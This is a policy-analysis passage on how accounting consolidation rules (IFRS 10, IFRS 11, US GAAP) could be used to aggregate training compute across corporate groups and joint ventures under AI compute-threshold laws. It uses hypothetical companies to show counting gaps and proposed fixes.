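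The link between power and returns is more demanding because it excludes agents, which are parties that make decisions mainly for someone else's benefit. If a single party can dismiss a manager without giving a reason, the manager is an agent. Otherwise, to determine whether it is an agent, the manager has to weigh how much discretion it has, what rights others hold, how it is paid and how much of its own money is at stake.

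The IASB illustrates this with a fund manager that has wide discretion and earns a market-rate fee. If the manager owns 2% of the fund and the investors can remove it only for breach of contract, it is an agent. If it owns 20% on the same terms, it might control the fund. With 20%, it is an agent if an independent board decides every year whether to reappoint it and other firms could do the work. The IASB refused to fix the percentage at which a manager stops being an agent.

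An investor must also treat its agents' decision-making rights as its own. These agents can include parties with no contract to act for it, such as a related company or somebody who bought shares with the investor's money. Alder therefore can't avoid controlling Birch by lending its executives the money to hold Birch's shares, if it can tell them how to vote.

### When the facts change

An investor has to reassess control whenever its power, its returns or the link between them changes. It can gain control without doing anything, for instance when another shareholder's right to block decisions expires. A breached loan condition can also change who has control, and in 2013 the committee that interprets the standards concluded that a lender's protective rights must be reassessed once a breach makes them exercisable. A change in market conditions doesn't alter the conclusion unless it also changes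 one of these three elements.

A parent consolidates a subsidiary from the day it gains control until the day it loses control. Training can take months, so a company might join or leave a group partway through a run.

### How much judgement the test takes

The IASB reviewed IFRS 10 and two related standards between 2019 and 2022. Its *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 10, IFRS 11 and IFRS 12* (2022) concluded that the standards were "working as intended". Most respondents agreed that investors could use IFRS 10 to decide whether they had control. Some described cases that needed significant judgement, including ones where the same information could support several conclusions. They asked for more guidance, but the IASB declined to write any and suggested sending specific questions to its interpretations committee.

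This is decent evidence that the test is workable, although the IASB was reviewing its own standard. Of the 84 comment letters, 28 came from companies that prepare accounts or from their industry bodies, and only four came from people who use accounts. The IASB also found eleven relevant academic studies, which gave mixed evidence on whether IFRS 10 had changed companies' conclusions about what they controlled.

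A regulator would also want to know how often two competent accountants reach different answers from the same facts, but the review didn't measure that. Such disagreements might be worse under a compute law, because a developer close to the threshold would have a strong reason to prefer whichever answer left a company out of the group.

### The two American models

Most leading AI developers are American, and American companies generally report under US GAAP, the accounting rules set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). The FASB worked with the IASB on consolidation from 2009, but in January 2011 it decided to keep most of its existing rules.

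US GAAP has two consolidation models. PwC explains that a company first checks whether the other entity is a variable interest entity, or VIE. Roughly, this is an entity with too little equity to finance itself, or one whose shareholders as a group lack the usual powers or risks. A party consolidates a VIE if it directs the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance and has a potentially significant share of its losses or benefits. This test is fairly close to the one in IFRS 10. For other entities, US GAAP uses the voting interest model, which generally requires a majority of the votes.

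IFRS 10 and US GAAP frequently agree on whether an investor controls a company, according to Deloitte's *Comparison of U.S. GAAP and IFRS Accounting Standards*, but they can differ when the investor is a large minority shareholder. In Deloitte's example, an investor has 46% of the votes and thousands of other shareholders have the rest. The investor can have power under IFRS 10, whereas US GAAP has no concept of control through a dominant minority stake.

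If Alder owned 46% of Birch on those terms and each company performed 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model, Alder's group would have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations under IFRS 10, which is above California's threshold. Under the voting interest model, Alder's group would have used only 6 × 10^25.

Options can also lead to different results under IFRS 10 and the voting interest model. Deloitte describes a company with two shareholders, holding 60% and 40%, where the smaller one has an option to buy half of the larger one's shares at a good price. Under IFRS 10, the smaller shareholder may already control the company, because exercising the option would take it to 70%. The voting interest model generally doesn't require it to count those extra votes, though the option may still be a sign of control.

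The American rules can also require consolidation where IFRS 10 would not. If several related parties together meet the VIE test but none meets it alone, the one most closely associated with the entity may have to consolidate it. IFRS 10 adds related parties' rights together only if one is acting for another. However, PwC notes that private companies can choose not to apply the VIE rules to entities under common control, an exemption that IFRS lacks.

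A compute law couldn't just refer to a developer's "consolidated group", because which companies are in that group depends on the accounting rules the developer uses. The law would have to name one set of rules, and if it named IFRS 10, many American developers would have to do an analysis that they don't currently do for their accounts.

### Applying the test to an AI subsidiary

Suppose Birch trains models and sells access to them. Its revenue depends heavily on how good the models are, so deciding what to train, setting the chip budget and choosing the head of research are almost certainly relevant activities. If Alder has 80% of the votes and appoints the board that makes these decisions, it controls both the company and the training. In ordinary cases like this, IFRS 10 works well for identifying who can direct the training.

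The control test works less well when training has little effect on returns. For example, Birch might earn 95% of its profit from advertising and also have a small research lab that trains one very large model. A contract gives Cedar, a research partner, the final say over everything the lab trains. Alder still controls Birch because Alder directs the advertising business, so the lab's operations would belong to Alder's group even though Cedar makes all the decisions about the model.

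IFRS 10 treats part of a company as a separate company only if that part's assets and debts are completely ring-fenced from the rest. A lab that shares Birch's money and chips would not meet that condition.

The medical example has an AI version. Cedar makes every decision about training a model until it is ready for release, and Alder makes every decision about pricing and selling it. If buyers care mainly about quality, Cedar probably has power over the company. If several rival models are about equally good and sales depend on price and distribution, Alder probably does. Control could shift from Cedar to Alder as the business develops, even though Cedar would still direct all the training.

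A customer can direct training without controlling the company that does it. Cedar might provide 90% of Birch's revenue and specify each model it wants, but under IFRS 10, economic dependence alone doesn't give Cedar power over Birch. The EU AI Act can still apply to Cedar as the provider if Cedar releases the model under its own name.

Conversely, a parent can control a company without directing its training. If Alder owns 70% of Birch and leaves all research decisions to Birch's staff, Alder still controls Birch. Lawmakers would probably want the same result in a compute law, since Alder could step in at any time.

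A safety veto is harder to classify. Suppose an independent committee can block any training run above 10^25 operations, and Alder can't overrule or replace its members. If Birch normally trains small models, the veto resembles a minority shareholder's veto over unusually large spending, so it is probably a protective right. If very large runs are Birch's main business, the committee can block ordinary decisions about a relevant activity. Its veto may then be substantive, and Alder could argue that it no longer controls Birch. A stronger safeguard strengthens that argument, so a compute law based on IFRS 10 would need to specify that safety vetoes don't remove a company from its group.

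The same problem could arise with regulators. A majority shareholder has no power under IFRS 10 if a regulator directs the relevant activities. Ordinary legal limits don't remove that power, but an emergency order putting a regulator in charge of Birch's training might.

### Returns and danger

Consolidated accounts are meant to show what a parent's shareholders and lenders stand to gain or lose. A fund manager may direct billions of dollars of its clients' money, and including all of it in the manager's accounts would make the manager look far richer than it is. IFRS 10 prevents this by requiring exposure to returns as part of its test for control.

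The requirement of exposure to variable returns has no obvious connection with how dangerous a model is. A model that can help somebody carry out a cyberattack is equally dangerous whether the company directing its training keeps the profits or passes them to clients. Most of the people it might harm have no financial interest in the developer.

A hypothetical management company, Elm, runs three AI labs for many outside investors. It decides what they train, earns a market-rate fee and owns 2% of each lab. The investors can remove it only for breach of contract. By analogy with the IASB's fund example, Elm is an agent and controls none of the labs. No single investor controls them either. If each lab performs 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model, Elm has directed 1.8 × 10^26 operations, but the labs have no common parent under IFRS 10. If Elm raised its stake in each lab to 20%, it might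 control all three, although it would still be directing the same training of the same model.

There are still reasons to consider returns. The IASB treats large exposure to returns as a sign that an investor may have power, because a party with a lot to lose has good reason to obtain decision-making rights. A company that profits from a model is also more likely to have the money for safeguards and fines. And IFRS 10 defines returns so broadly that requiring them would rarely exclude an ordinary corporate parent.

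The test is less certain for nonprofits, because a charity might direct a lab but be unable to take any profit from it, and it isn't clear whether advancing the charity's mission would count as a return. During the IASB's review, respondents raised the issue of assessing control over not-for-profit entities, and the IASB decided to take no action.

A compute law could drop the returns requirement and assign responsibility to whoever can direct the training. Elm would then be responsible for the three labs. But if Alder hired a contractor to manage Birch's training and could dismiss it at any time, the contractor might be responsible for that training, even though Alder is the more sensible choice. To deal with this, the law could keep the part of the agency rule that attributes operations to a party that can dismiss the manager without cause, and to the manager if no single party can.

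## Turning consolidation into a count of training operations

Once the control test has determined which companies belong to a group, the parent adds up their accounts, removes transactions between them and shows outside shareholders' share separately. A count of training operations can follow the same procedure, with some changes.

Let c(e, m) be the number of operations that company e spent on training model m. The count for the whole group G is then

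C(m, G) = Σ c(e, m), summed over every company e in G

The count adds up the operations that all companies in a group use to train a single model. No per-model threshold uses the total across all the models a group trains, and a rule based on that total would cover very different groups. For example, a group that trains twenty small models with 8 × 10^24 operations each uses 1.6 × 10^26 operations altogether. That total exceeds California's threshold, although no single model reaches even the EU's.

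In defining G, a compute law would need to drop at least one exception in the IASB's standard. Under that standard, an investment entity (roughly, a fund that holds companies only for investment returns and tracks their fair value) doesn't consolidate most of the companies it controls, but shows each of them as an investment. A fund that controlled two labs could therefore leave both out of its group, even if it could dictate what they trained.

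### When grouping changes the result

Let T be the threshold. Adding up a group's operations takes a model over the line only when

c(e, m) ≤ T for every company e, but C(m, G) > T

So grouping matters only if no company has crossed the threshold alone. If one has, the law already applies to it, and the group count can at most make the parent answerable too. Nothing would change for a group that keeps each training run inside one company.

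The condition also limits how much a group can train by splitting a run. A group with n companies can't put more than n × T operations into a model without at least one company crossing the threshold T. To stay within California's threshold, a group would have to split a run as large as Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 operations, among at least five companies.

Grouping matters much more for a threshold that applies to a company's activities as a whole, because any spending by a second company in the group changes the total. For example, a law might cover companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If Alder spends $700 million on language models and its subsidiary Birch spends $400 million on models for robots, the law applies only if it adds their budgets, which total $1.1 billion. Under a per-model threshold, there would be nothing to add together, because the two companies have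 no model in common.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for a threshold of this kind. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Training compute may be becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding when it came out in 2024, but its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this type also do better when they have more computing power to reason with after training, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count.

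A rule for companies can cover risks that don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithmic secret from a foreign government, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example when one is a capable agent and the other is weaker but can provide information that would help somebody make a biological weapon. A rule for companies also doesn't have to specify when a modified model becomes a new one.

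The main arguments for compute thresholds are practical. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that compute is relatively easy to define and measure, and that a high threshold exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says that regulators have been able to track scarce resources such as chips and energy to see which companies were scaling up, though this depended on pretraining being the main source of progress.

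Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute that compute is easy to define. If a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice? If a model above the threshold discovers a better architecture, is a smaller model built on that architecture also covered? Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not the other.

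These are real problems, but a spending threshold has problems too. A large software company would have to decide how much of its engineering budget was advanced AI research, and it would have an incentive to give a low figure. The exemption for small developers is not a reason to prefer either measure, since a $1 billion spending threshold exempts them too. The exemption could even be a weakness, since Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their rule would miss dangerous models if companies well behind the frontier became able to build them.

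A law can also combine the two approaches. They suggest, as one option, covering any developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and then regulating its risky activities generally. California's law, passed two months later, is fairly similar. The EU has kept its per-model threshold for now. Mayer Brown's summary of the July 2026 amendments lists no change to it, but reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex.

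The obvious way to avoid a company-level threshold is to split the research budget among several new companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this, for example through the common-control tests in banking regulation, and that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be conspicuous. They are probably right about deliberate evasion, but a group might have five research subsidiaries for ordinary reasons, such as having bought three of them. The sample wording refers to "an individual or entity" and doesn't specify whether to add the subsidiaries' budgets together. Regulating companies therefore requires a group rule more than regulating models does.

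Consolidated accounts would suit that purpose well, because the threshold is already set in money. If Birch spends $600 million on research and bills Alder for it, each company records a cost of $600 million. Adding the two would give $1.2 billion, which is above the threshold. Consolidation removes the internal bill and leaves the $600 million the group spent.

### Three companies, one model

Per-model thresholds need more adaptation. Suppose Alder now owns all of Birch and 60% of a third company, Hazel, and all three work on the same model. The control count adds all the operations of every company Alder controls. An equity-share count would add each company's operations in proportion to Alder's ownership.

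| Company | Alder's stake | Operations spent | Control count | Equity-share count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | – | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Birch | 100% | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Hazel | 60% | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^25 |

The control count follows IFRS 10 and includes all of Hazel's training operations, even though outsiders hold 40% of the company. Those outsiders have a claim to part of Hazel's profits and net assets, but not to its training operations, all of which went into the model. A compute report could therefore leave out the separate line that financial accounts include for outside shareholders.

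With these figures, the choice makes no legal difference, because both totals are below California's threshold and Alder has passed the EU's on its own. But if Hazel had used 4 × 10^25 operations, the control count would be 1.1 × 10^26, above California's threshold, and the equity-share count would be 9.4 × 10^25, below it. Under an equity-share rule, a group near the threshold could lower its count by selling shares in a subsidiary that it continued to control, without changing the training.

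### Counting shared work once

Consolidation removes Birch's bill to Alder but keeps the wages Birch paid its researchers, because that money left the group. Similarly, a compute count leaves out the transfer of a model or dataset within the group but includes the operations that produced it.

It is easy to count operations twice when companies pass weights to each other. Suppose Alder trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations and gives copies to Birch and Hazel. Each trains its copy with another 1.5 × 10^24, and Alder then merges the two versions by averaging their weights. The companies performed 6 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Adding the 7.5 × 10^24 operations used to produce each version would count Alder's training twice and give 1.5 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

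The formula avoids the error because c(e, m) covers only the work each company did itself. The European Commission's guidelines, which have an annex on measuring training compute, tell providers to include the compute behind merged weights but don't mention weights with a common ancestor. Since the AI Act's threshold applies to the compute used in training, the better reading seems to be that the base model's compute counts once.

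The operations used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has produced, should also be counted only once. If Birch uses 4 × 10^24 operations to generate text for Alder's model, the count should include them under Birch, and Alder shouldn't add them again when it receives the text.

Suppose, though, that Alder trains two models on the same text, using 7 × 10^24 operations for each. Each model learned from the whole dataset, so each model's total should include all 4 × 10^24 operations that went into the text. Both totals then come to 1.1 × 10^25 and cross the EU's threshold. Dividing the text's operations between the models, as an accountant might divide a shared cost between two products, would put each at 9 × 10^24. A company-wide total would include the dataset only once, so it is smaller than the sum of the individual models' totals.

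### What goes into the total

The European Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The annex then lists exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, written for an industry body of leading AI developers, covers some of the same ground:

| Computation | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not addressed |
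| Generating public synthetic data | Doesn't count | Not addressed |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Doesn't count | Not addressed |
| Failed experiments | Don't count if they only taught researchers something | Discarded branches don't count |
| Recomputing values to save memory | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Combining separately trained models | All their training counts | All of it counts if the developer then trains them together |
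| Permitted inaccuracy | 30% of the estimate | Approximations that change the total by under 5% |

Counting discarded samples can greatly increase the total. If Birch generates 100 answers to each problem and keeps the best ten, the European Commission counts the operations behind all 100, because Birch needed them all to find the ten. If only the kept answers counted, the 4 × 10^24 operations in the earlier example would fall to about 4 × 10^23.

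Publishing the data removes these operations from the count. The exception exists because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text. That makes sense for data from strangers, but Alder knows what Birch generated. A group could use the exception deliberately, though its competitors could then use the data too. A group rule could close the gap by counting any synthetic data that a group member produced, whether public or not.

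The exclusion of teacher models is a bigger gap. Suppose Alder trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^24 to generate private training text with it. Birch then trains a student on that text with 7 × 10^24. The student's total is 9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold, because generating the synthetic text counts but training the teacher doesn't. Including the teacher's training would bring the total to 5.9 × 10^25. Consolidating Alder and Birch wouldn't change the student's total, since the annex would exclude the teacher's training even if one company had done everything. A law that included teachers would have to count each teacher's training once toward each student's total, however many companies the student passed through.

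Failed experiments are a more curious case. The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a better training method. AI systems now do a growing share of this research. If Birch's AI agents run the experiments and work out the new method themselves, the exception doesn't literally apply, so the compute would count under the general rule. The Commission probably didn't intend this, but it expects to revise the list as technology changes.

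Companies in a group also have to measure compute in the same way. IFRS 10 requires a parent to adjust a subsidiary's figures if the subsidiary uses different accounting policies, and compute figures need the same adjustment. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate values and recalculating them later. Recalculating everything adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, which raises the count by a third. If Hazel took its 2 × 10^25 operations from chip logs that included this extra work, Alder should enter only 1.5 × 10^25, which would lower the group's total from 9 × 10^25 to 8.5 × 10^25.

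Adding companies' figures together doesn't increase the maximum percentage error. If each figure is within 30% of the truth, so is their sum. But an error of that size matters near a threshold such as 10^25, since a provider could report 8 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

The two sets of rules may also give different totals for a model with several versions. Suppose Alder trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and then Alder and Birch each use another 6 × 10^23 to make their own version. The Frontier Model Forum would count each version separately, at 9.6 × 10^24, and if several versions exceeded a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in each six-month period. But under the European Commission's lifecycle rule, if Birch works on Alder's behalf, one could argue that both versions' training belongs in a single total of 1.02 × 10^25, which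 is above the 10^25 threshold.

### Buying a company during training

Accounts cover a fixed period, usually a year, whereas training compute accumulates over a model's life. IFRS 10 also allows a subsidiary's figures to be up to three months out of date if aligning its reporting date with the parent's is impracticable. In the first worked example, 10,000 A100s almost reached the EU's threshold in three months. A parent that has two weeks to notify the Commission therefore needs a running total from each subsidiary.

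An acquisition in the middle of a training run raises a harder problem. Birch, still independent, has used 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model when Alder buys Birch. After the purchase, Birch uses another 2 × 10^25 operations on the model and Alder uses 3 × 10^25. Training the model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company reached 10^26 alone.

Under IFRS 10, a parent includes a subsidiary's income and expenses only from the day it gains control. If training operations are treated like expenses, the count for Alder's group is 5 × 10^25, well below California's threshold. But the parent also takes over the subsidiary's assets as they stand on that day, including anything it built up in earlier years. A half-trained model is more like an asset, because its weights contain the results of all the earlier training. On that view, the group adds the earlier 7 × 10^25 to its count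 on the day of the purchase and ends at 1.2 × 10^26.

The asset treatment is better for a per-model threshold. Otherwise a group could avoid the threshold by letting an independent company do most of the training and buying that company shortly before the training ends.

For a company-level threshold, it is more reasonable to start counting on the day of the purchase. If Alder spends $700 million a year on research and buys Birch on 1 September, when Birch is spending $40 million a month, the consolidated figure for that year is $860 million. A full year of spending by both companies would be $1.18 billion. Alder's group stays under a $1 billion threshold for the first year and crosses it in the next, unless the law counts a full twelve months of spending by companies acquired during the year. The delay matters less here because the threshold is meant to identify large companies, and the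 group will still be large a year later.

### Spinning a company off

A group can also split up during training. Alder has used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and Birch has used 3 × 10^25 on the same model. Alder then distributes its shares in Birch to its own shareholders and no longer controls Birch, which takes a copy of the weights. Birch trains the model with another 4 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.3 × 10^26.

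When a parent loses control of a subsidiary, it removes the subsidiary's assets and debts from the consolidated accounts. Applying the same rule directly to training operations would leave Alder with 6 × 10^25 operations and Birch with (3 + 4) × 10^25 = 7 × 10^25. Both totals are below California's threshold, although Birch has a model well above it.

The problem comes from assigning operations to companies when the results of those operations are in the weights. Under a better rule, Birch would count all the operations that went into the weights it received, which gives (9 + 4) × 10^25 = 13 × 10^25. Alder would still count 9 × 10^25 for its own copy of the earlier model. Both groups' counts would then include the same 9 × 10^25 operations, but this isn't double counting because there are now two models. Financial accounting has no equivalent, since a parent can no longer use a factory that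 leaves with a subsidiary.

The same rule would help if Alder bought a half-trained model instead of the company that trained it. Under the control count, the seller's operations would stay outside Alder's group, even though Alder would have the same weights as if it had bought the company.

Without a limit, though, the rule would also apply to a startup that fine-tunes a large open model. One could borrow the EU's one-third test and make a company inherit earlier operations only if its own training adds more than a third as many. Birch adds 4 × 10^25 operations to 9 × 10^25, or about 44%, so it would inherit the earlier operations, while a startup adding 1% would not. A lower limit might be sensible for companies that have recently left the same group. Otherwise, Birch could add just under 3 × 10^25 operations and inherit nothing, even though its model would have taken almost 1.2 × 10^26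 in total.

A spin-off might also be temporary. Alder could release Birch just before reaching the threshold, let it finish the training, and then buy it back or license the finished model. Under IFRS 10, a parent that gives up control in several steps may have to treat them as one transaction if, for example, it planned them together, one step depends on another, or one makes no economic sense alone. The IASB gives the example of selling some shares below market price and making up the difference on a later sale.

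A regulator could use these signs to identify a spin-off that a group had arranged to avoid a threshold. But the accounting rule only determines how to record a real loss of control, so a compute law would have to go further and count Birch as part of Alder's group throughout. The regulator would also need access to the contracts, because the number of operations alone wouldn't show whether Alder had already agreed to take the model back.

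## Joint ventures and shared training projects

Two developers can own a company together on terms that give neither of them control. The company then belongs to neither developer's group, so a count based on control leaves its training compute out of both groups' totals. IFRS 11, which the IASB issued alongside IFRS 10, covers such arrangements.

### Joint control

The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 11 Joint Arrangements* sets a two-step test for joint control. The parties first check whether all of them, or some of them, control the arrangement together, as IFRS 10 defines control. They then check whether decisions about the relevant activities need the unanimous consent of those parties. If so, those parties have joint control, and each can stop the others from acting without its consent.

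Suppose Alder and an unrelated developer, Cedar, each own half of a new company, Rowan. Their contract requires 51% of the votes to approve Rowan's budget or choose what it trains. Neither owner has 51%, so both must agree, which gives them joint control even if the contract never uses the term. Sending deadlocks to an arbitrator doesn't change this. But if Alder had a casting vote on these decisions, it could direct Rowan alone and would have to consolidate it.

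If three labs each have a third of the votes and any two can decide, no lab's consent is essential, so none has joint control unless the contract names the labs that must agree. A veto over exceptional matters, such as selling the whole company, is only a protective right, so it doesn't give its holder joint control.

### Shares of assets and the equity method

A joint arrangement is either a joint operation or a joint venture. In a joint operation, the parties have rights to the assets and obligations for the debts, and each party records its share of the assets, debts, revenue and expenses. In a joint venture, the parties have rights only to the net assets, which are the assets minus the debts. Each party records its stake as an investment and applies the equity method from IAS 28, the standard on associates and joint ventures.

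Under the equity method, an owner records its stake at cost, adds its share of later profits, and subtracts its share of losses and any dividends it receives. Suppose Alder and Cedar each put €200 million into Rowan, which spends €60 million on training in its first year and earns nothing. If Rowan is a joint venture, Alder's accounts show a stake of €170 million and a €30 million share of Rowan's loss. If it's a joint operation with equal shares, Alder still loses €30 million, but it records that amount as training costs among its own expenses and includes half of Rowan's chips in its assets.

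A large owner can combine many equity-method investments in a single line on its balance sheet. SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) lists all of the group's as one ¥739 billion item, out of total assets of ¥60.7 trillion.

The equity method is poorly suited to counting computing operations because it relies on subtracting a company's debts from its assets, and operations have no equivalent of debts. Applied strictly, the method adds none of Rowan's operations to either owner's total. Despite its name, the equity-share count is closer to proportionate consolidation, an older method in which each owner of a jointly controlled company included its percentage of every asset and expense. IFRS 11 ended that method for joint ventures.

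### A 50:50 example

Alder trains the first stage of a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, Cedar trains the second with another 4 × 10^25, and Rowan, a joint venture, finishes it with 8 × 10^25.

| Count | Calculation (× 10^25) | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control count, each owner | 4 | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| Control count, Rowan | 8 | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| Equity-share count, each owner | 4 + half of 8 | 8 × 10^25 | No |
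| Project count | 4 + 4 + 8 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes |

Only the project count shows that the model is above California's threshold. Rowan's own operations don't cross it, but under one reading of California's clause on later training, the operations used to produce the weights Rowan received would also count, and the total would cross it. Rowan would then be a frontier developer, but perhaps not a large one. If "control" has its IFRS 10 meaning, neither owner controls Rowan, so neither is its affiliate and their revenue doesn't count toward the $500 million. But a court could decide that an owner with half the votes and a veto does control Rowan.

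The control count also depends heavily on the contract. If Alder had a casting vote, it would have to add all of Rowan's operations to its own, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. If it gave up that vote, its count would return to 4 × 10^25, even though the same companies would be doing the same training. The equity-share count is 8 × 10^25 in both cases.

Under the control count, Alder, Cedar and Rowan could together use 3 × 10^26 operations to train one model, 10^26 each, without any of them crossing California's threshold. Each further joint venture would add another 10^26. Under the equity-share count, the two owners' totals add up to the whole project, so at least one owner must cross the threshold once the project passes 2 × 10^26, however many ventures they set up. The equity-share count is better, but it still lets two companies train a model with twice as many operations as one company could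 use without crossing the threshold.

### Legal form and contract terms

An arrangement without a separate company or other legal structure is always a joint operation. If Alder and Cedar shared a cluster under a contract without creating Rowan, each would record its agreed share.

A joint arrangement is harder to classify when it is run through a separate company. The owners first consider the company's legal form. An ordinary limited company owns its assets and owes its debts, which points to a joint venture. The owners' contract can make it a joint operation instead by giving them direct rights to the assets and obligations for the debts. Even without such terms, other facts can make it a joint operation, particularly if the company exists to supply its owners and relies almost entirely on their payments to pay its debts.

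Rowan would therefore probably be a joint operation if it supplied its models only to Alder and Cedar and they covered all its costs. If it sold half its output, by value, to outside customers and used that money to pay its lenders, it would probably be a joint venture. Whether every researcher at Rowan came from one of the owners would matter little, because the IASB's interpretations committee concluded in 2015 that the classification depends on the owners' enforceable rights and obligations, however closely they are involved in running the company.

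Whether a shared project is classified as a joint operation or a joint venture can decide whether a threshold applies. Suppose two owners each perform 6 × 10^25 operations on their own and the shared stage takes another 9 × 10^25. In a joint operation with equal shares, each owner records 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 × 10^25, just above California's threshold of 10^26. In a joint venture, each owner records 6 × 10^25 and the venture records 9 × 10^25, so none of the three crosses it. Two developers already planning to train together could get the second result by putting the shared stage into a limited company with outside customers.

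The committee accepted that two similar arrangements could be classified differently because only one of them used a separate company. It saw no conflict with economic substance, because a separate company can change who owns the assets and owes the debts. That is reasonable for accounts, since Rowan's lenders usually can't collect from Alder if Rowan fails. But training a model through a separate company doesn't make the model less capable.

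Dividing the training operations between the owners is awkward too. The committee also considered joint operations whose owners buy output in different proportions from their stakes, but declined to develop guidance on which proportion to use. The problem is worse for AI models because Alder and Cedar can each take a complete copy of Rowan's weights, whereas a tonne of steel from a shared mill goes to only one owner. Each would then have a model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train, but an equity-share count of only 8 × 10^25.

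### Treating partners as one developer

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, start from the project instead. They would count all the compute a developer uses to develop a model, including compute for teacher models and discarded branches. Their definition of a developer can include several legal entities "in formal partnership", which they chose to stop companies from avoiding a threshold by dividing the work.

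Under their definition, Alder, Cedar and Rowan are one developer with 1.6 × 10^26 operations. This holds whether Rowan is a joint operation or a joint venture, and whether or not Alder has a casting vote. The three labs that decide by majority would also be one developer, although none of them has joint control. The definition works much better than joint control for projects between independent companies.

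The paper doesn't define a formal partnership, however. Alder might have contracts with a cloud company, a data supplier and a customer that tests early versions. Treating too many of them as partners would do little harm to the count, since a company that performed no operations for the model would add nothing to it. Deciding who has to file the reports and pay the fines is harder, and the paper makes no recommendations about what a threshold should trigger. A law could make every partner responsible, or it could assign responsibility to a coordinator, as the European Commission does with consortia.

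Casper and colleagues would exempt open models and datasets that a developer gets free from others, partly because the compute that went into them may be unknown and partly because everyone already has access to them. A startup that fine-tunes another developer's open model would therefore count only its own work. The same would be true of a large lab that adds 8 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 9 × 10^25, which is harder to accept. They mention that regulators may want a separate rule for further training of open models that were already above a threshold, like one in a California bill that failed in 2024.

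The exemption for published models would also let a developer publish a half-trained model, download it again and leave out the compute already used. One proposed fix is to count the training compute of any model the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before development of the new model began. Suppose Alder trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and Cedar adds another 6 × 10^25 a month later. If the two companies had agreed to do this, they count as one developer and the total is 1.2 × 10^26. Without an agreement, Cedar counts only its own 6 × 10^25.

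Partners might try waiting seven months between the two stages. A regulator could argue that Cedar was continuing a development that began before the release, so the six-month period never started. The wait would also let the model become outdated and give competitors time to use the published weights.

### Cooperation without a contract

A definition based on contracts can miss companies in the same group. Alder can tell the board of its subsidiary Birch what to train, so it doesn't need a contract with Birch. The two companies might then have no formal partnership, although IFRS 10 would put them in one group. A compute law would probably need both a control test for subsidiaries and a contract test for independent partners.

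Independent companies can also cooperate informally. Alder might publish a half-trained model with detailed notes on how to continue, expecting Cedar to follow them and publish the result. If neither company has promised anything, Casper and colleagues' definition doesn't group them together. Such cooperation is most plausible with open models. A company is unlikely to hand over private weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars without a contract, since the recipient could sell access to them or give nothing in return.

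IFRS 11 could help with agreements that companies avoid putting in a signed contract. According to the IFRS Foundation, an enforceable arrangement is often in writing but doesn't have to be, and documented discussions can be evidence of one. A compute law could adopt the same rule. Emails in which Alder and Cedar agreed to split a training run might then be enough to show an arrangement. The rule wouldn't cover two companies that merely expected each other to cooperate, though New York's phrase "acting in concert" might.

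Casper and colleagues leave it to more detailed standards to cover crowdsourced and federated training, in which many participants contribute to one model. If 5,000 volunteers each contribute 3 × 10^22 operations, training uses 1.5 × 10^26 operations in total. The volunteers may all have accepted the same terms of use, which is a contract of sorts, but a regulator would gain nothing by requiring a safety framework from each of them. It makes sense to hold the organiser responsible instead, even if it performs no operations itself.

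### Stargate

Stargate is probably the best-known joint venture in AI, but its purpose was to build data centres, and it has largely stopped being a joint venture. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that would spend $500 billion over four years on infrastructure for OpenAI. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment firm MGX were to provide the initial equity, with SoftBank responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture* that the two lead partners would invest equal amounts. Equal investments don't establish joint control, which would have depended on how the partners made decisions.

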